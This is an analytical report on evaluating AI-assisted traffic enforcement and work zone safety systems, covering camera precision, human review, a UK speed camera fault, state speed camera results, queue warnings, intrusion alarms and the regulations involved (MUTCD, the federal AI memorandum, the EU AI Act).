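Each camera photographs drivers and their vehicles, and software from Acusensus, an Australian company, picks out the images likely to show an offence and sends them to an Arkansas Highway Police officer stationed beyond the work zone. The officer looks at the photograph and decides whether to stop the vehicle. There are no tickets by mail, and signs warn drivers about the cameras. SlashGear describes officers as pulling over a flagged vehicle to assess the offence, but Parker told Carscoops that an officer verifies each photograph before deciding on a stop. The order matters because only a check before the stop can spare an innocent driver from being pulled over.

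The first reported results are 70 citations and 571 warnings since mid-January, a count UCA News quotes from the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. UCA News gives no end date for the count. The cameras detect both phone use and speeding, but the quoted sentence doesn't separate the two.

Parker said the system deletes all images the same day unless an officer keeps one for court. AASHTO Journal's *Arkansas Work Zone Cameras See Handheld Device Use* reports that state law forbids keeping the data unless police use it to issue a warning or citation. Carscoops reports, without naming a source, that Arkansas does not track false positives.

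### What warnings and citations leave out

The 641 warnings and citations include only cases in which an officer accepted a flag and stopped the driver. They leave out flags that the officer rejected or never opened, and stops that ended without action because the driver had been holding a wallet rather than a phone. The total number of flags therefore can't be worked out from the 641, and could have been 700 or 7,000.

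The ratio of warnings to citations doesn't show how reliable the flags were either. About 11% of the drivers in the count got a citation. For the speed cameras, the figure was 17%, based on the 6,794 warnings and 1,373 citations in ARDOT's slide deck *Speed Safety Cameras*. Officers may give warnings because a programme is new or a driver has a good explanation, so a warning doesn't show that the flag was doubtful.

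Even the number of flags would not be enough, because police can act on only a few of them. If the 556 flags in the earlier example arrive over ten hours, there is one about every 65 seconds. An officer who spends 12 minutes on each stop misses about 11 flags during each one and can make at most 50 stops in the shift. At most 9% of the flags would lead to a stop, although 65% were correct.

The same problem affects figures from automated fines. Carscoops reports that one Acusensus camera in Athens flagged nearly 2,500 violations in four days and triggered 1,000 fines. The rest may have been errors, duplicates, unreadable plates or cases that nobody had processed yet.

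### Counting errors without keeping every image

An agency can measure much of this with daily counts that contain no personal data. The officer's screen can have three buttons for each flag, "phone", "no phone" and "can't tell", and the system can count the flags that nobody opened. After a stop, the officer can record whether the driver had a phone. The agency can keep all of these counts even if it deletes the images each night.

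Suppose an officer reviews 120 flags in a day and marks 78 as phones, 30 as no phone and 12 as unclear. If the officer judged the other 108 correctly, precision is between 65% and 75%, depending on how many of the unclear images show phones. That range applies to all the flags only if the reviewed ones are typical of the rest, which they won't be if the officer skips most of those that arrive in heavy traffic.

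The agency needs someone else to audit the officer's decisions. A second trained person could label 40 randomly chosen flags each day before the nightly deletion, without knowing what the officer decided. After ten days, the auditor would have labeled 400 flags, enough to estimate a precision of 65% to within about five percentage points. The auditor needs to see the driver's hands but not the face or the plate, so software can blur both. The agency would keep the labels and delete the images.

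This same-day audit seems compatible with Arkansas's rule against keeping data, though the agency's lawyers would have to confirm that an auditor may view the images. A stored sample would let a later investigator repeat the audit, but it would need stricter protection, such as encryption, a log of everyone who opens it and a fixed deletion date. In Arkansas, storing it would probably also require a change in the law.

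Random samples are less useful for finding phones that the software missed. In the example, 40 of the 19,444 unflagged drivers were holding a phone, so an auditor who looked at 1,000 of those images would find about two. Staged tests on a closed road are more efficient. Volunteers can drive past the camera holding a phone, a wallet, a cup or nothing, by day and at night, in cars and in trucks with high cabs.

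### A larger trial in the West Midlands

A trial in the English West Midlands flagged far more potential offences than the number of stops Arkansas has reported. Acusensus cameras monitored roads outside fire stations in Birmingham and Wolverhampton for two weeks in March 2026. Luck, in *Motorists urged to belt up and switch off after AI-powered road safety*, reports that the regional authority counted 1,920 potential phone offences and 17,075 potential seatbelt offences.

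These flags are only potential cases, and police took no action on them. The region's mayor nevertheless called the number of people taking risks "frankly shocking". The reports don't give a precision figure, so nobody outside the trial can tell how many people actually took risks. They also don't say how many vehicles passed, so the share of drivers flagged is unknown.

To check accuracy, operators in the trial examined 8,024 randomly chosen images, according to UNIAN's *AI-powered cameras have detected thousands of traffic violators*. The article doesn't give the result or say whether the sample came from the flagged images or from all images. If it came from the flagged images, it was large enough to estimate the share of flags that were correct to within about one percentage point. Other agencies would learn more from that result than from the count of 19,000 flags.

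When British police use these cameras for enforcement, a person reviews each image before a driver receives a warning letter or a notice of prosecution, UNIAN reports. Unlike the officer in Arkansas, this reviewer doesn't have to decide before the car drives past. But reviewing all the images flagged in the trial would take 53 hours at 10 seconds each, or 317 hours at a minute each. A programme with fixed staffing will be under pressure to review them quickly.

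### Speed cameras out of step with the signs

In December 2025, National Highways, the government-owned company that runs England's motorways and major A roads, announced that some of its speed cameras had used the wrong limit (*Fix being rolled out after variable speed camera anomaly*, 2025). These cameras enforce variable limits, which change on electronic signs as traffic builds up or clears. The reported fault did not involve image recognition, and the roads were not work zones. But contractors also change the limit in work zones, sometimes every night, so cameras there could also use the wrong limit.

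Suppose a sign changes from 40 to 60 mph and a driver passes eight seconds later at 55 mph. If the camera is still using the 40 mph limit, it records the driver as 15 mph over. Highways News' *National Highways admits to thousands of drivers being incorrectly fined for speeding* gives a similar example, with a delay of around 10 seconds before the camera updates. A later report, Auto Express' *154 speed cameras deactivated after drivers are wrongly fined*, gives a programmed delay of 17.33 seconds and adds that it may also have let drivers escape a penalty just after the limit dropped.

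Motori Magazine's *Autovelox Inghilterra* explains that errors arose when the limit changed and then changed back within that window, which left the camera using an old value. The independent review that the government commissioned from Tracy Westall also attributes the errors to rapid changes in the limit, according to Primary Ignition's *Westall review finds 154 National Highways cameras in 22 police areas caused* (2026). This explanation fits the low number of errors, since 154 cameras would probably have made more than two errors a day if every rise in the limit had caused one.

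National Highways found about 2,650 wrong activations between 2021 and 2025, out of roughly 6 million on the affected cameras, or one in about 2,300. If all the other activations were correct, the cameras had a precision of 99.96%, far higher than in any of the phone examples.

The effect on enforcement was much larger. Lightwood, a transport minister, told Parliament in *Speed enforcement on the Strategic Road Network* that police chiefs had instructed the affected forces to cancel cases in progress, whether or not the fault had affected them. Tens of thousands of drivers had their speed awareness courses cancelled, and police dropped thousands of fixed penalties and prosecutions. A small systematic error can therefore discredit many correct records, a risk that average precision doesn't reflect.

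Human review did not prevent any of this. The government's guidance page, *National Highways variable speed camera anomaly*, explains that the police examine the evidence before deciding whether to prosecute. But a reviewer who saw a speed of 55 and a limit of 40 had no reason to doubt the record, and a second reviewer would have agreed. A driver's dashcam footage of the sign revealed the fault. Avon and Somerset police alerted National Highways in January 2025, and Westall writes that the problem could have stayed undetected without that footage.

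A work zone camera needs an independent record of the speed limit. It can photograph the sign in the same frame as the car, or the agency can compare the camera's data with a log from the sign. The system can also discard every record from the 30 seconds after the limit changes. With 20 changes a day, the agency would lose only ten minutes of enforcement daily. After each upgrade, staff can drive a test car past the camera at a known speed while the limit goes up, down and back within a few seconds.

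National Highways said in December 2025 that it had developed a data check to prevent further wrong prosecutions. The fix was still not in place in October 2026, according to Ames's critical blog post *Speed camera go-slow continues* (2026). Further tests then revealed another possible fault from the same upgrade. National Highways estimated that the conditions that could cause it had a probability of no more than 0.1%, and it had no evidence that any driver had been affected. The Home Office still revoked the cameras' type approval, the status that makes their data easier to use in court (Primary Ignition, *Home Office revokes type approval for HADECS3X cameras after 2,650 wrongful activations*, 2026).

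### How much a reviewer can catch

When checking for phone use, a reviewer can at least see the disputed object, but a still photograph through a windscreen may show only a dark rectangle in a hand. The reviewer and the software also rely on the same picture, so if glare causes the software to mistake a wallet for a phone, the reviewer may make the same mistake. Their errors are therefore not independent, and multiplying the two error rates is the wrong way to estimate how often both will be wrong.

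Roadside officers have little time to check a flag. A car at 60 mph takes two minutes to travel two miles. If the image takes 10 seconds to arrive and the officer needs 30 seconds to spot the car and pull out safely, at most 80 seconds remain for the decision. If three flags arrive together, the officer has less than half a minute for each. An agency should log how long each image stays open, because an officer who accepts most flags in two seconds is probably not checking them. Officers, like signal operators, can become less careful after months of mostly correct flags.

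The agency can measure reviewers' accuracy with test images whose correct answers are known. It photographs volunteers in parked cars with phones and similar objects, then mixes the pictures into the queue. The screen has to identify a test as soon as the officer decides, so that nobody goes looking for the car. If an officer accepts 5 out of 100 test images that show no phone, the officer's true error rate on such images is probably between 2% and 11%. At 5%, an officer who reviewed all 196 wrong flags in the earlier example would accept about ten of them.

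That figure is too low if the test images are easier to judge than the ones the software gets wrong in use. The software flags the wallets that look most like phones, so the test set should consist mainly of images it has wrongly flagged.

Reviewers can also disagree with each other. Suppose two people label the same 200 flags separately, each sees a phone in 65% of them, and they agree on 85%. If they had guessed at random in those proportions, they would still have agreed on 54.5% (0.65² + 0.35²). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

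$$\kappa = \frac{0.85 - 0.545}{1 - 0.545} = 0.67$$

A value of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. In this example, the reviewers disagree about 30 of the 200 drivers, so whether police stop those drivers depends on which reviewer is on duty. The agency can reduce such differences with a written rule that officers must let a driver go unless they can point to a feature of a phone, such as a lit screen or a camera lens.

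### The harm of a mistaken stop

A driver who is wrongly fined by mail can get the money back, but some other losses are harder to repay. In England, the Press Association understood that most of the drivers wrongly caught speeding had taken speed awareness courses, according to The Independent's *How motorists can claim money back if wrongly caught speeding*. The number wrongly prosecuted was thought to be in the low double digits, and a very small number had wrongly lost their licences. Members of the House of Lords asked about drivers who had lost their jobs along with their licences, and about higher insurance premiums that drivers might be unable to prove.

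A mistaken roadside stop harms the driver before anyone can correct the error. The driver has to pull over beside fast traffic and answer to a police officer, and a tense encounter can escalate. An officer who is busy with an innocent driver can't stop the next one who is holding a phone. But the driver can explain at once, while someone who receives a letter weeks later may not remember the journey. Parker gave this as a reason for keeping an officer involved, since the conversation may lead to a warning instead of a citation.

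In the first Arkansas count, 89% of recorded outcomes were warnings. Warnings carry no fine, so few drivers have a reason to contest them, and courts are unlikely to examine the evidence. Appeals could therefore reveal only a small share of any mistakes.

Same-day deletion protects the thousands of drivers police never stop, but it can hurt a driver they stop by mistake. If the officer finds no phone and lets the driver go, the system deletes the photograph that night, so a driver who complains the following week has no image to support the complaint. An agency could keep the image for 30 days after every stop and give the driver a reference number to request it. Arkansas would probably have to amend its law first, because the law's exception to same-day deletion covers only images that lead to a warning or citation.

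## Measuring whether work zone cameras and alarms protect people

A speed camera can identify every speeding driver correctly and still not make a road crew safer, for example if drivers brake at the camera and speed up again before they reach the workers. To find out whether a camera protects anyone, an agency has to measure speeds, crashes and injuries. Fairly consistent evidence shows that cameras reduce speeding in work zones, but there is much less evidence that they reduce crashes. Researchers are mostly still testing whether alarms and inspection software work properly.

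### Why work zones are hard to study

Unlike an intersection, a work zone may last one night or one summer, and its layout changes as the crew moves along the road. A before-and-after comparison can therefore measure the effect of a new lane closure as well as the camera's. The cameras are also temporary. Staff in Washington State tow each one to a site for a shift of up to eight hours and then return it to storage, according to the state transportation department's *Work Zone Speed Camera Program 2025 Annual Report* (2025). The first 314 deployments, between April and September 2025, covered 20 projects.

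Crashes are also too few for a quick answer. Buffalo Toronto Public Media's *New York adding speed cameras to more highway work zones* (2026) reports 366 work zone crashes in 2025 on highways run by New York's transportation department and 228 on the Thruway, the state's toll road. Even if researchers could divide all 594 evenly between zones with and without cameras, about 300 in each group, they could detect only a change of about 16% or more, by the same calculation as for adaptive signals. A camera in New York also runs for at most eight hours a day, so many crashes in a "camera zone" may happen when no camera is running.

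### A study that an agency could run

The agency can pair work zones that have similar traffic and the same road type, speed limit, lane closure and working hours, then randomly pick one zone in each pair to get a camera. Random selection keeps regression to the mean from biasing the comparison. Regression to the mean could affect Washington's results because elevated speeding and collision risk are among the state's reasons for selecting a site, according to Washington State Patrol's *Work Zone Speed Safety Camera Program Report* (2025).

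Radar units should record speeds at four places in every zone: before the first warning sign, at the camera (or the matching spot in the zone without one), beside the crew, and half a mile beyond the work. If average speeds are 65 mph before the sign, 55 at the camera and 64 beside the crew, the camera has done almost nothing to protect the workers. Measurements should begin after the lane closure is in place but before any camera signs go up. Hours with queues have to be left out because congestion slows drivers with or without a camera.

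Suppose the share of drivers going more than 10 mph over the limit falls from 5% to 3% in the camera zones and from 5% to 4.5% in the others. That is a 40% drop in the camera zones, but part of it would have happened anyway. Compared with the 4.5% in the other zones, the reduction is 33%.

Evaluators need to adjust crash counts for traffic. A three-mile zone with 30,000 vehicles a day for 180 days has 16.2 million vehicle-miles of travel. If it has 12 crashes, the rate is 0.74 per million vehicle-miles. If a similar zone lasts 60 days and has eight crashes, its rate is 1.48, twice as high despite the lower count.

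Evaluations should count injuries separately for workers hit by passing traffic, workers hit by construction vehicles (whom speed cameras can't protect), and drivers and passengers. Official totals often combine these groups. Newsday reports that vehicles entered closed areas of New York work zones 322 times in one year, with two deaths and 138 injuries "to highway workers and people traveling". Even a large drop in that injury total wouldn't show whether workers were safer.

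With 12 crashes per zone, detecting a 30% reduction would take about 90 crashes in each group, or eight pairs of zones, which a large state could manage. Detecting a 10% reduction would take about 67 pairs. Detecting a reduction in worker injuries would take far more, so states would have to collect injury data in the same way and pool the results.

### What Washington measured in its first year

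The number of notices mailed is the easiest figure for a camera programme to publish and the least informative about safety. Washington mailed about 34,000 by the end of September 2025, but monthly deployments had risen from 12 in April to 117 in September, so the number of notices would have grown even if drivers were slowing down. Processing delays also affect the count. According to the Washington State Patrol, 2,869 of the 11,513 recorded events that did not lead to a notice ran out of time before processing was complete. The patrol and the state's transportation department disagree on how many events the cameras recorded over the same period, reporting 45,648 and 48,242 respectively.

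Repeat offences are not a much better measure. WSDOT gives a repeat rate of 8%, but someone who drove through a zone only once had no chance to offend there again. The department expects the rate to rise as the programme grows.

Speed data are more useful. Consultants compared four projects before and after the cameras arrived and found that excessive speeding (above the threshold for a notice) fell by 17% on average. That is a relative reduction, so if 10% of drivers had exceeded the threshold before, 8.3% would have done so afterward. The drop was larger in the first two or three months of enforcement, as much as 38%. Excessive speeding was also lower on days when a camera was present, which is some evidence that the camera itself had an effect.

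On Interstate 5 near a military base south of Tacoma, where the limit was 60 mph, the 85th percentile speed (the speed that 85% of drivers stay at or below) was 68.5 mph in January 2025. It fell to 62.5 mph during enforcement. With a one-second reaction time and the comfortable braking rate used earlier for yellow lights, a driver at the lower speed needs about 93 feet less to stop for a worker on foot.

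Some of that reduction came before anyone could get a notice. Speeds on I-5 dropped while the department was still testing an unsigned trailer and holding press events, so publicity or the sight of the trailer seems to have slowed some drivers. The department says the cameras and their signs were the only difference in the zones it studied, but it had no matched zones without them to confirm this. It also can't separate the effect of the cameras from that of the signs.

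In June 2026, WSDOT's *Speed cameras bring another layer of safety to eastern Washington work zones* reported that the share of drivers speeding on the same part of I-5 fell from over 60% to "as low as 30%" during enforcement, though 30% is the best result rather than the average. Whatcom News' *WSDOT reports speed camera program results* (2026) reported 20% fewer speeding vehicles on State Route 522 after the deployments had ended, so some of the effect may continue once the cameras are gone.

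Washington had not evaluated the cameras' effect on crashes by the end of 2025. No crash had happened at a site during active enforcement, according to its annual report, but the cameras had run for at most about 2,500 hours. If the state had an average of 300 active work zones (a number made up for illustration), its 1,559 work zone crashes in 2025 would average one per zone about every 1,700 hours. At that rate, there would be roughly a 20% chance of no crashes in 2,500 hours even if the cameras had no effect. Fatal work zone collisions statewide rose from seven to nine that year, but this is equally weak evidence about the effect of six cameras.

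### Pennsylvania's longer record

Pennsylvania has used work zone cameras since before the pandemic, and its figures come closest to a long-term evaluation. In 2023, 19% of traffic in camera zones was speeding and 3.5% was at least 11 mph over the limit, according to the *2024 AWZSE Annual Report* (2024) from the state's transportation department, PennDOT. By 2025, these shares had fallen to 15.8% and 2.0%, according to PennDOT's *2026 WZSSC Annual Report* (2026). Both years' figures cover April to October, which removes most seasonal differences, but they probably come from different projects.

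The reduction in speeding sounds much larger when officials express it as a percentage rather than in percentage points. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Automated Work Zone Enforcement in Pennsylvania Reduced Speeding by 10.7 Percentage Points* (2026) also reports a 2.3-point drop in excessive speeding. AASHTO Journal's *PennDOT Activates Work Zone Speed Camera Program* puts the reductions at 38% for speeding and 47% for excessive speeding. If both sources describe the same comparison, speeding fell from about 28% of vehicles to 17.5%, and excessive speeding from 4.9% to 2.6%. Both descriptions would then be correct, but "47%" could lead a reader to think that cameras had affected nearly half of all drivers.

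The claim about crashes has become stronger as people repeated it. Pennsylvania Turnpike Commission's *Automated work zone speed enforcement has reduced speeding crashes* gives reductions of 15 to 50%, only for projects with crash data. Later versions omit the 15% figure. AASHTO Journal gives only "up to 50 percent", and in TribLive officials cite a 50% decline where an enforcement vehicle was present. Chance could also produce a range as wide as 15 to 50% on small projects. If a project has 20 crashes in each period, the standard error of the change is about 32%.

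TribLive also reports that work zone crashes statewide fell 28%, from 1,805 in 2018 to 1,293 in 2022. That count includes zones that never had a camera, and the pandemic changed traffic during those years. PennDOT's stronger argument is that work zone crashes fell while total crashes in the state rose. But that comparison still can't show how much the cameras contributed without data on the number of work zones and the traffic through them.

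A smaller pilot in Connecticut supports the finding on speeds. CTDOT, the state's transportation department, compared speeds before and during enforcement at five sites. Speeds fell at all five, significantly at four, and speeding at two work zones on Interstate 95 dropped by 17 to 18%. The department credits the combination of enforcement, signs and its publicity campaign. The reduction in speeding is unlikely to be chance, because three states had similar results, although all three relied mainly on before-and-after comparisons.

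### New York's 30% claim

AASHTO Journal's *State DOTs Expand Use of Work Zone Speed Cameras* quotes New York's transportation commissioner, Marie Therese Dominguez, as saying that the state's programme is "slowing drivers down by 30 percent in work zones with a speed camera". The statement doesn't define the 30%.

In Thruway work zones with a 45 mph limit, the average speed fell from 47 mph in May 2023 to 43 mph in November, according to Finger Lakes Daily News. That is a drop of 8.5%, so the 30% figure can't be the reduction in average speed.

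FHWA's *Case Study of New York State's Work Zone Speed Safety Camera Program* has a closer match. The share of vehicles going more than 10 mph over the limit fell from 3.5% in July 2023 to 2.3% in December, a relative drop of 34%. The commissioner may have meant a similar measure. But these are the highest and lowest months in the year's data, and full enforcement began in May, so July is not a baseline from before the cameras. December also has worse weather and less daylight. After drivers complained that they didn't know the speed limit, the agencies also began requiring an extra limit sign ahead of each zone, which could have slowed traffic even without cameras.

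The claim that drivers are 30% slower is false for the Thruway work zones with published speeds. A claim that 30% fewer drivers go well over the limit would be plausible, but it would still need a proper baseline. Neither claim is about crashes. In 2025, work zone crashes on the Thruway reached their highest level since 2020, with 28 people injured, according to *State ramps up work zone safety push as crashes rise* (2026). That doesn't show that the cameras failed, because roadwork or traffic may have increased and most zones have no camera at any given time.

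State law requires the agencies to report crashes in work zones with and without cameras, which is the right comparison. FHWA's case study draws on the first of these reports and gives violations, speeds and costs, but no crash comparison. Comparison zones were hard to find at first because the eligible highways rarely had many more work zones than the state had cameras. In 2026, New York extended the programme to almost all state-run highways. If eligible zones now outnumber cameras, the state can choose at random which ones get cameras and make a fair comparison at little extra cost.

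### Warning letters without fines

Minnesota plans to use cameras without fining anyone. When a camera records a vehicle at 10 mph over the work zone limit, MnDOT, the state's transportation department, will mail the owner a warning for the first, fifth and tenth violations. The pilot covers up to four work zones through 2028. AASHTO Journal reported that tests on Interstate 35W and Highway 65 would begin later in the summer of 2026, but MnDOT's project page gives no start date, study design or results.

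Some useful experiments are easier without fines. An agency could measure speeds for two weeks with nothing in place, two weeks with signs alone, and two weeks with signs, cameras and letters. Zones could start on different dates so that a change in the weather doesn't affect them all at the same step. This would show how much the signs alone affect speeds, which Washington's data don't show.

The agency could also test the letters by randomly delaying half of the first letters by a month and comparing how often vehicles in each group were caught again during that month. The delay would be harder to defend if the letters carried fines, since drivers in the delayed group could get several fines before they heard about the first.

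Four work zones are too few to measure an effect on crashes, and a pilot that issues only warnings can't measure what a fine would add. Washington's program may help measure the effect of a fine, because its first notices carried no fine until July 2026, when the amount rose to $125. If speeding changed suddenly then at sites where nothing else changed, that would be evidence of the fine's effect. MnDOT states on its page that cameras elsewhere have cut speeding of 10 mph or more by as much as 88% and crashes with deaths or serious injuries by 19 to 56%, but it doesn't name the studies. The pilot should be able to test the speeding claim in Minnesota, but it can't realistically test the claim about crashes.

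### Queue warnings in Missouri

Queue warnings must work within a minute or two, so an evaluation must check their timing as well as their accuracy. In *TSMO Strategies and Automation in Work Zones*, Jackels, Falero and colleagues (2026) tracked a system on Interstate 44 in Springfield, Missouri, for 180 days in 2025. In each direction, four radar sensors covered the last 2.5 miles before the work zone. If at least three vehicles averaged less than 40 mph for one to two minutes, electronic signs further back warned of slow traffic. Below about 20 mph, the signs warned of stopped traffic. The warning stayed up until traffic had moved freely for three minutes.

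The researchers worked out from the sensor data when each sign should have changed, and compared this with its log:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{correct changes}}{\text{correct changes} + \text{false changes} + \text{missed changes}}$$

| Direction | Accuracy | False changes | Missed changes | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastbound | 84.9% | 4.3% | 10.9% | 55 seconds |
| Westbound | 80.8% | 4.3% | 14.9% | 59 seconds |

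These figures slightly understate how often the system missed a change it should have made, because the denominator includes false changes. The system missed about 11% of the changes it should have made eastbound and 16% westbound. Some of these misses were failures to take a warning down, which are less dangerous than failures to put one up.

The percentages measure only whether the signs followed the sensors. If a radar unit missed a queue, a blank sign counted as correct. Jackels and colleagues also left out periods when sensors weren't working properly, and the least reliable sensor was down for almost 15 days in total. A driver's chance of getting a needed warning was therefore probably lower than the accuracy figures. An independent camera near the end of the queue would have shown how often drivers got the warnings they needed.

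A car travelling at 60 mph covers almost a mile during the median delay. About 30,000 vehicles a day travel eastbound, so roughly 20 pass each sign in that minute without a warning. About 72% of the changes came within a minute, but 143 of the 4,073 took more than ten minutes. Queues also grew past the furthest sensor 17 times, once for almost three hours. When that happens, the system can't locate the end of the queue, and drivers may reach it sooner than the sign indicated.

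Daily checks helped the system work. Before the study period, the researchers found that the vendor had mistakenly programmed the sensors with different thresholds. Later, they told the project manager when sensors died. The results may therefore be better than a similar system would achieve without daily checks.

Jackels and colleagues couldn't reliably determine whether drivers slowed down, because most of the signs didn't have both a sensor beside them and another a mile further on. With both sensors, the delay would allow a comparison between drivers who pass a sign just before it changes and those who pass just after. Both groups are heading for the same queue, but only the second has seen the warning. If the second group is slower a mile later, before the queue comes into view, the warning probably slowed them.

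### Three seconds to get out of the way

Intrusion alarms leave even less time. A vehicle at 60 mph covers 88 feet each second, so an alarm that detects it 300 feet from a worker gives about 3.4 seconds. Part of that goes to the equipment and to the worker's own reaction:

$$t = \frac{d}{v} - t_{\text{system}} - t_{\text{reaction}}$$

If the system takes 0.8 seconds to recognise the vehicle and sound the alarm, and the worker takes one second to react, the worker has 1.6 seconds left to move. At 8 feet per second, the worker can cover about 13 feet, roughly the width of a lane. If the system takes two seconds instead, the worker has 0.4 seconds, enough for a single step. For a worker who needs five seconds to climb out of a trench, the system would have to detect the vehicle about 600 feet away.

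Earlier detection causes more false alarms, because a car that drifts towards the cones at 600 feet will usually drift back. Suppose 10,000 vehicles pass during a shift and the system wrongly sounds the alarm for only one of them. If a real intrusion happens once every 200 shifts, the crew will hear 200 false alarms for each real one and will probably stop looking up. An evaluation should therefore report false alarms per shift.

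The National Academies describe field trials of wearable alarms in Virginia, Pennsylvania and Iowa. Workers wore a small device in a vest pocket or on a hard hat, and a base station tracked everyone's position. The system could warn workers that a vehicle was about to enter the work area, that they were close to the edge of the safe area, or that a nearby machine had started to move.

The tracking software can count alerts by type, urgency and time of day, and map where they occurred. Those counts don't show whether an alert was correct or whether the worker moved. Checking that requires comparing the alerts with video, and the trials used a trailer with cameras and radar that could record possible intrusions. The transportation departments also picked contractors they expected to volunteer, who may run safer sites than average. The Virginia trials took place at five work zones between April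 and June 2024, far too few to detect any effect on injuries.

Staged tests would show more in less time. On a closed road, a driver can steer a car through a line of cones while volunteers well out of its path wear the devices and ear protection near a running generator. Observers time how long each volunteer takes to notice the alarm and start moving. They should repeat the test after several weeks of normal use, without telling the volunteers which day, because a worker who expects the alarm will react faster.

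### Software that inspects signs and barriers

The best-documented project on work zone inspection has no results yet. The Transportation Research Board's *Low-Cost AI-Based System for Temporary Traffic Control Review* describes a $149,935 project at the Texas A&M Transportation Institute. The board listed the project as active in June 2026. A conventional inspection typically takes three people, one to drive, one to take photographs and one to write notes. With the new system, one inspector would drive through with a dashcam and upload the footage. A vision language model, which interprets images and text together, would then mark possible faults for the inspector to check.

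The researchers plan to test the software in at least three active Texas work zones that also have conventional inspections, so the two can be compared directly. However, three zones may not contain many faults. If inspectors found 40 and the software found 36 of them, its true detection rate could plausibly be from 77% to 96%. The team plans to use past inspection reports for training and testing, but those reports leave out whatever the inspectors missed. Removing a few signs where traffic is closed off would allow a test with known faults.

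A less accurate inspection can still be an improvement if it happens more often. If a perfect inspection takes place every 30 days, a fallen sign stays down for 15 days on average. Software that catches 80% of faults and runs every week would cut this to about five days. This estimate assumes that missing a fault one week doesn't make a miss more likely the next, but a sign that the software misses in the shadow of a bridge may be in the same shadow a week later. The project should record how long each fault lasts before someone repairs it, as well as the number of faults found, because the duration is what matters to drivers and workers.

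### How strong the evidence is

| System | Outcome measured | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Speed cameras | Share of drivers speeding | Moderate: reductions in Pennsylvania, Washington and Connecticut, mostly without matched zones |
| Speed cameras | Crashes | Weak: 15 to 50% fewer on selected Pennsylvania projects; no evaluation yet in Washington's first annual report |
| Speed cameras | Worker injuries | None: official counts combine workers with drivers and passengers |
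| Warning letters without fines | None yet | None: the Minnesota pilot has published no results |
| Queue warnings | Accuracy and delay of the signs | Moderate for the equipment, from one closely monitored site; none on whether drivers slow down |
| Intrusion alarms | Alerts during short field trials | Weak: too few sites to measure injuries |
| AI inspection of signs and barriers | None yet | None: the Texas project is still under way |

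## Arranging independent evaluation through law and contracts

Evidence about AI signals and work zone cameras is often missing because nobody had to collect it. The American federal rules described here require planning for some projects and an evaluation for unusual devices, but they don't require anyone outside the agency and the vendor to test a signal controller. The European Union's AI Act requires more testing but lets the vendor do it. An agency that wants an independent evaluation usually has to require one in the contract.

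### The national traffic manual

FHWA's *MUTCD* (2023) bans any traffic control device that doesn't comply with it, unless FHWA has approved an experiment or given interim approval. The manual defines these devices as signs, signals, markings and other things that communicate a message to road users. This definition clearly covers the lights drivers see, but it's less clear whether it covers the software that controls their timing. A learned controller that shows ordinary signals and keeps the required clearance intervals probably doesn't need approval as an experiment. However, the manual states that a practice isn't permitted just because it isn't banned, and it recommends contacting FHWA about any practice it doesn't address.

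A new kind of display or marking is more likely to need approval. For example, the blue circles in Chandler that show pedestrians where to stand might count as a traffic control device. An agency planning something similar can ask FHWA for an official interpretation.

The experiment process is a good model even for agencies that don't have to follow it. Only the public body responsible for the road can apply, so a vendor can't run an experiment on its own. In its application, the agency has to state a hypothesis, explain how it will measure the result, and name comparison sites or justify not having any. It then reports to FHWA every six months, and FHWA's approval lapses if the agency misses two reports in a row. If the agency finds the device may be causing a safety problem, it has to end the experiment.

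FHWA also requires the agency, the manufacturer and the supplier to certify that the experimental device is in the public domain. This doesn't give the agency access to the vendor's software, because internal parts such as a circuit board can still have legal protection.

Enforcement cameras are outside this process. The manual lists photo enforcement systems among the equipment that does not count as a traffic control device.

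### Conditions on federal money

A second rule covers intelligent transportation system (ITS) projects, which use electronics and software to manage traffic. Any ITS project that uses highway trust funds must be based on a systems engineering analysis, according to FHWA's *ITS Architecture Implementation Program*. Knopp (2022), in *Systems Engineering for ITS Projects*, lists seven things the analysis must contain, including each agency's responsibilities, the system's requirements, the testing procedures, and the staff and money needed to run the system. H-GAC, the Houston area's regional council, quotes the rule that an agency must show compliance before it gets authorisation to spend the money. An agency that doesn't comply loses federal funds for the project, according to USDOT.

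Knopp, then FHWA's head of operations, gives upgrades to existing signals as an example of work the rule doesn't cover. A vendor could call a learned controller an upgrade, since it uses the signals already on the street. But Knopp also recommends FHWA's model documents for adaptive control, which suggests that FHWA expects an analysis for at least some of these systems. He treats new software, new connections between systems and inexperienced users as signs of higher risk, and an agency's first learned controller would usually involve all three.

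States can go further. MnDOT's *Intelligent Transportation Systems (ITS) Systems Engineering (SE)* applies the same process to state-funded projects that connect to other systems, and MnDOT lists smart work zones among its applications. A city that pays for a controller from its own budget may have no federal duty to do the analysis.

### The federal AI memorandum

The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), presumes that AI is "high-impact" if it is a principal basis for safety-critical decisions in traffic control systems. The memorandum binds only federal agencies, so it could apply to a traffic signal that a federal agency operates in a national park, but not to one run by a city, county or state. A federal grant for a city's own signals doesn't appear to change this, because the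 memorandum covers AI that federal agencies develop, use or acquire.

Its definition of AI excludes systems that follow only rules written by people. That leaves out actuated control and probably many conventional adaptive systems. The definition would cover a learned controller or a camera detector trained on images.

A federal agency that uses high-impact AI has to test the system before use, assess its impact, train operators, monitor the results and, where practicable, provide a fail-safe. Agencies had until April 2026 to document that they were doing this. If the vendor won't share its code, the agency can still test the system by feeding it inputs and checking the outputs. It can also send test data to the vendor and get the results back. In that case the agency should withhold some of the data, because a vendor that has seen every test case can tune its product to pass.

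The memorandum requires an independent reviewer for the impact assessment, but the reviewer can be a colleague in the same agency who didn't work on the system. It also exempts small, short pilots from the minimum practices under certain conditions. Signal trials often start as pilots, so a city that copies the memorandum should omit that exemption.

### When the EU treats a traffic system as high-risk

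Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI. These include AI used as a safety component in the management and operation of road traffic, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. In May 2026, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gave examples of what this covers. The table follows the draft's reasoning.

| System | High-risk? | Reason |
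|---|---|---|
| AI that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights | Yes | It directly affects road safety |
| AI that gives some road users priority and tells drivers how long a light will stay red | Yes | A malfunction could cause collisions or hold up ambulances |
| AI that analyses traffic flow but triggers no changes on the road | No | Traffic management works without it |
| AI that detects speeding, red-light running or phone use | Not as law enforcement or biometrics | It checks whether someone broke a road safety rule |
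| Number plate reader | Not as law enforcement or biometrics | It identifies vehicles, not people |

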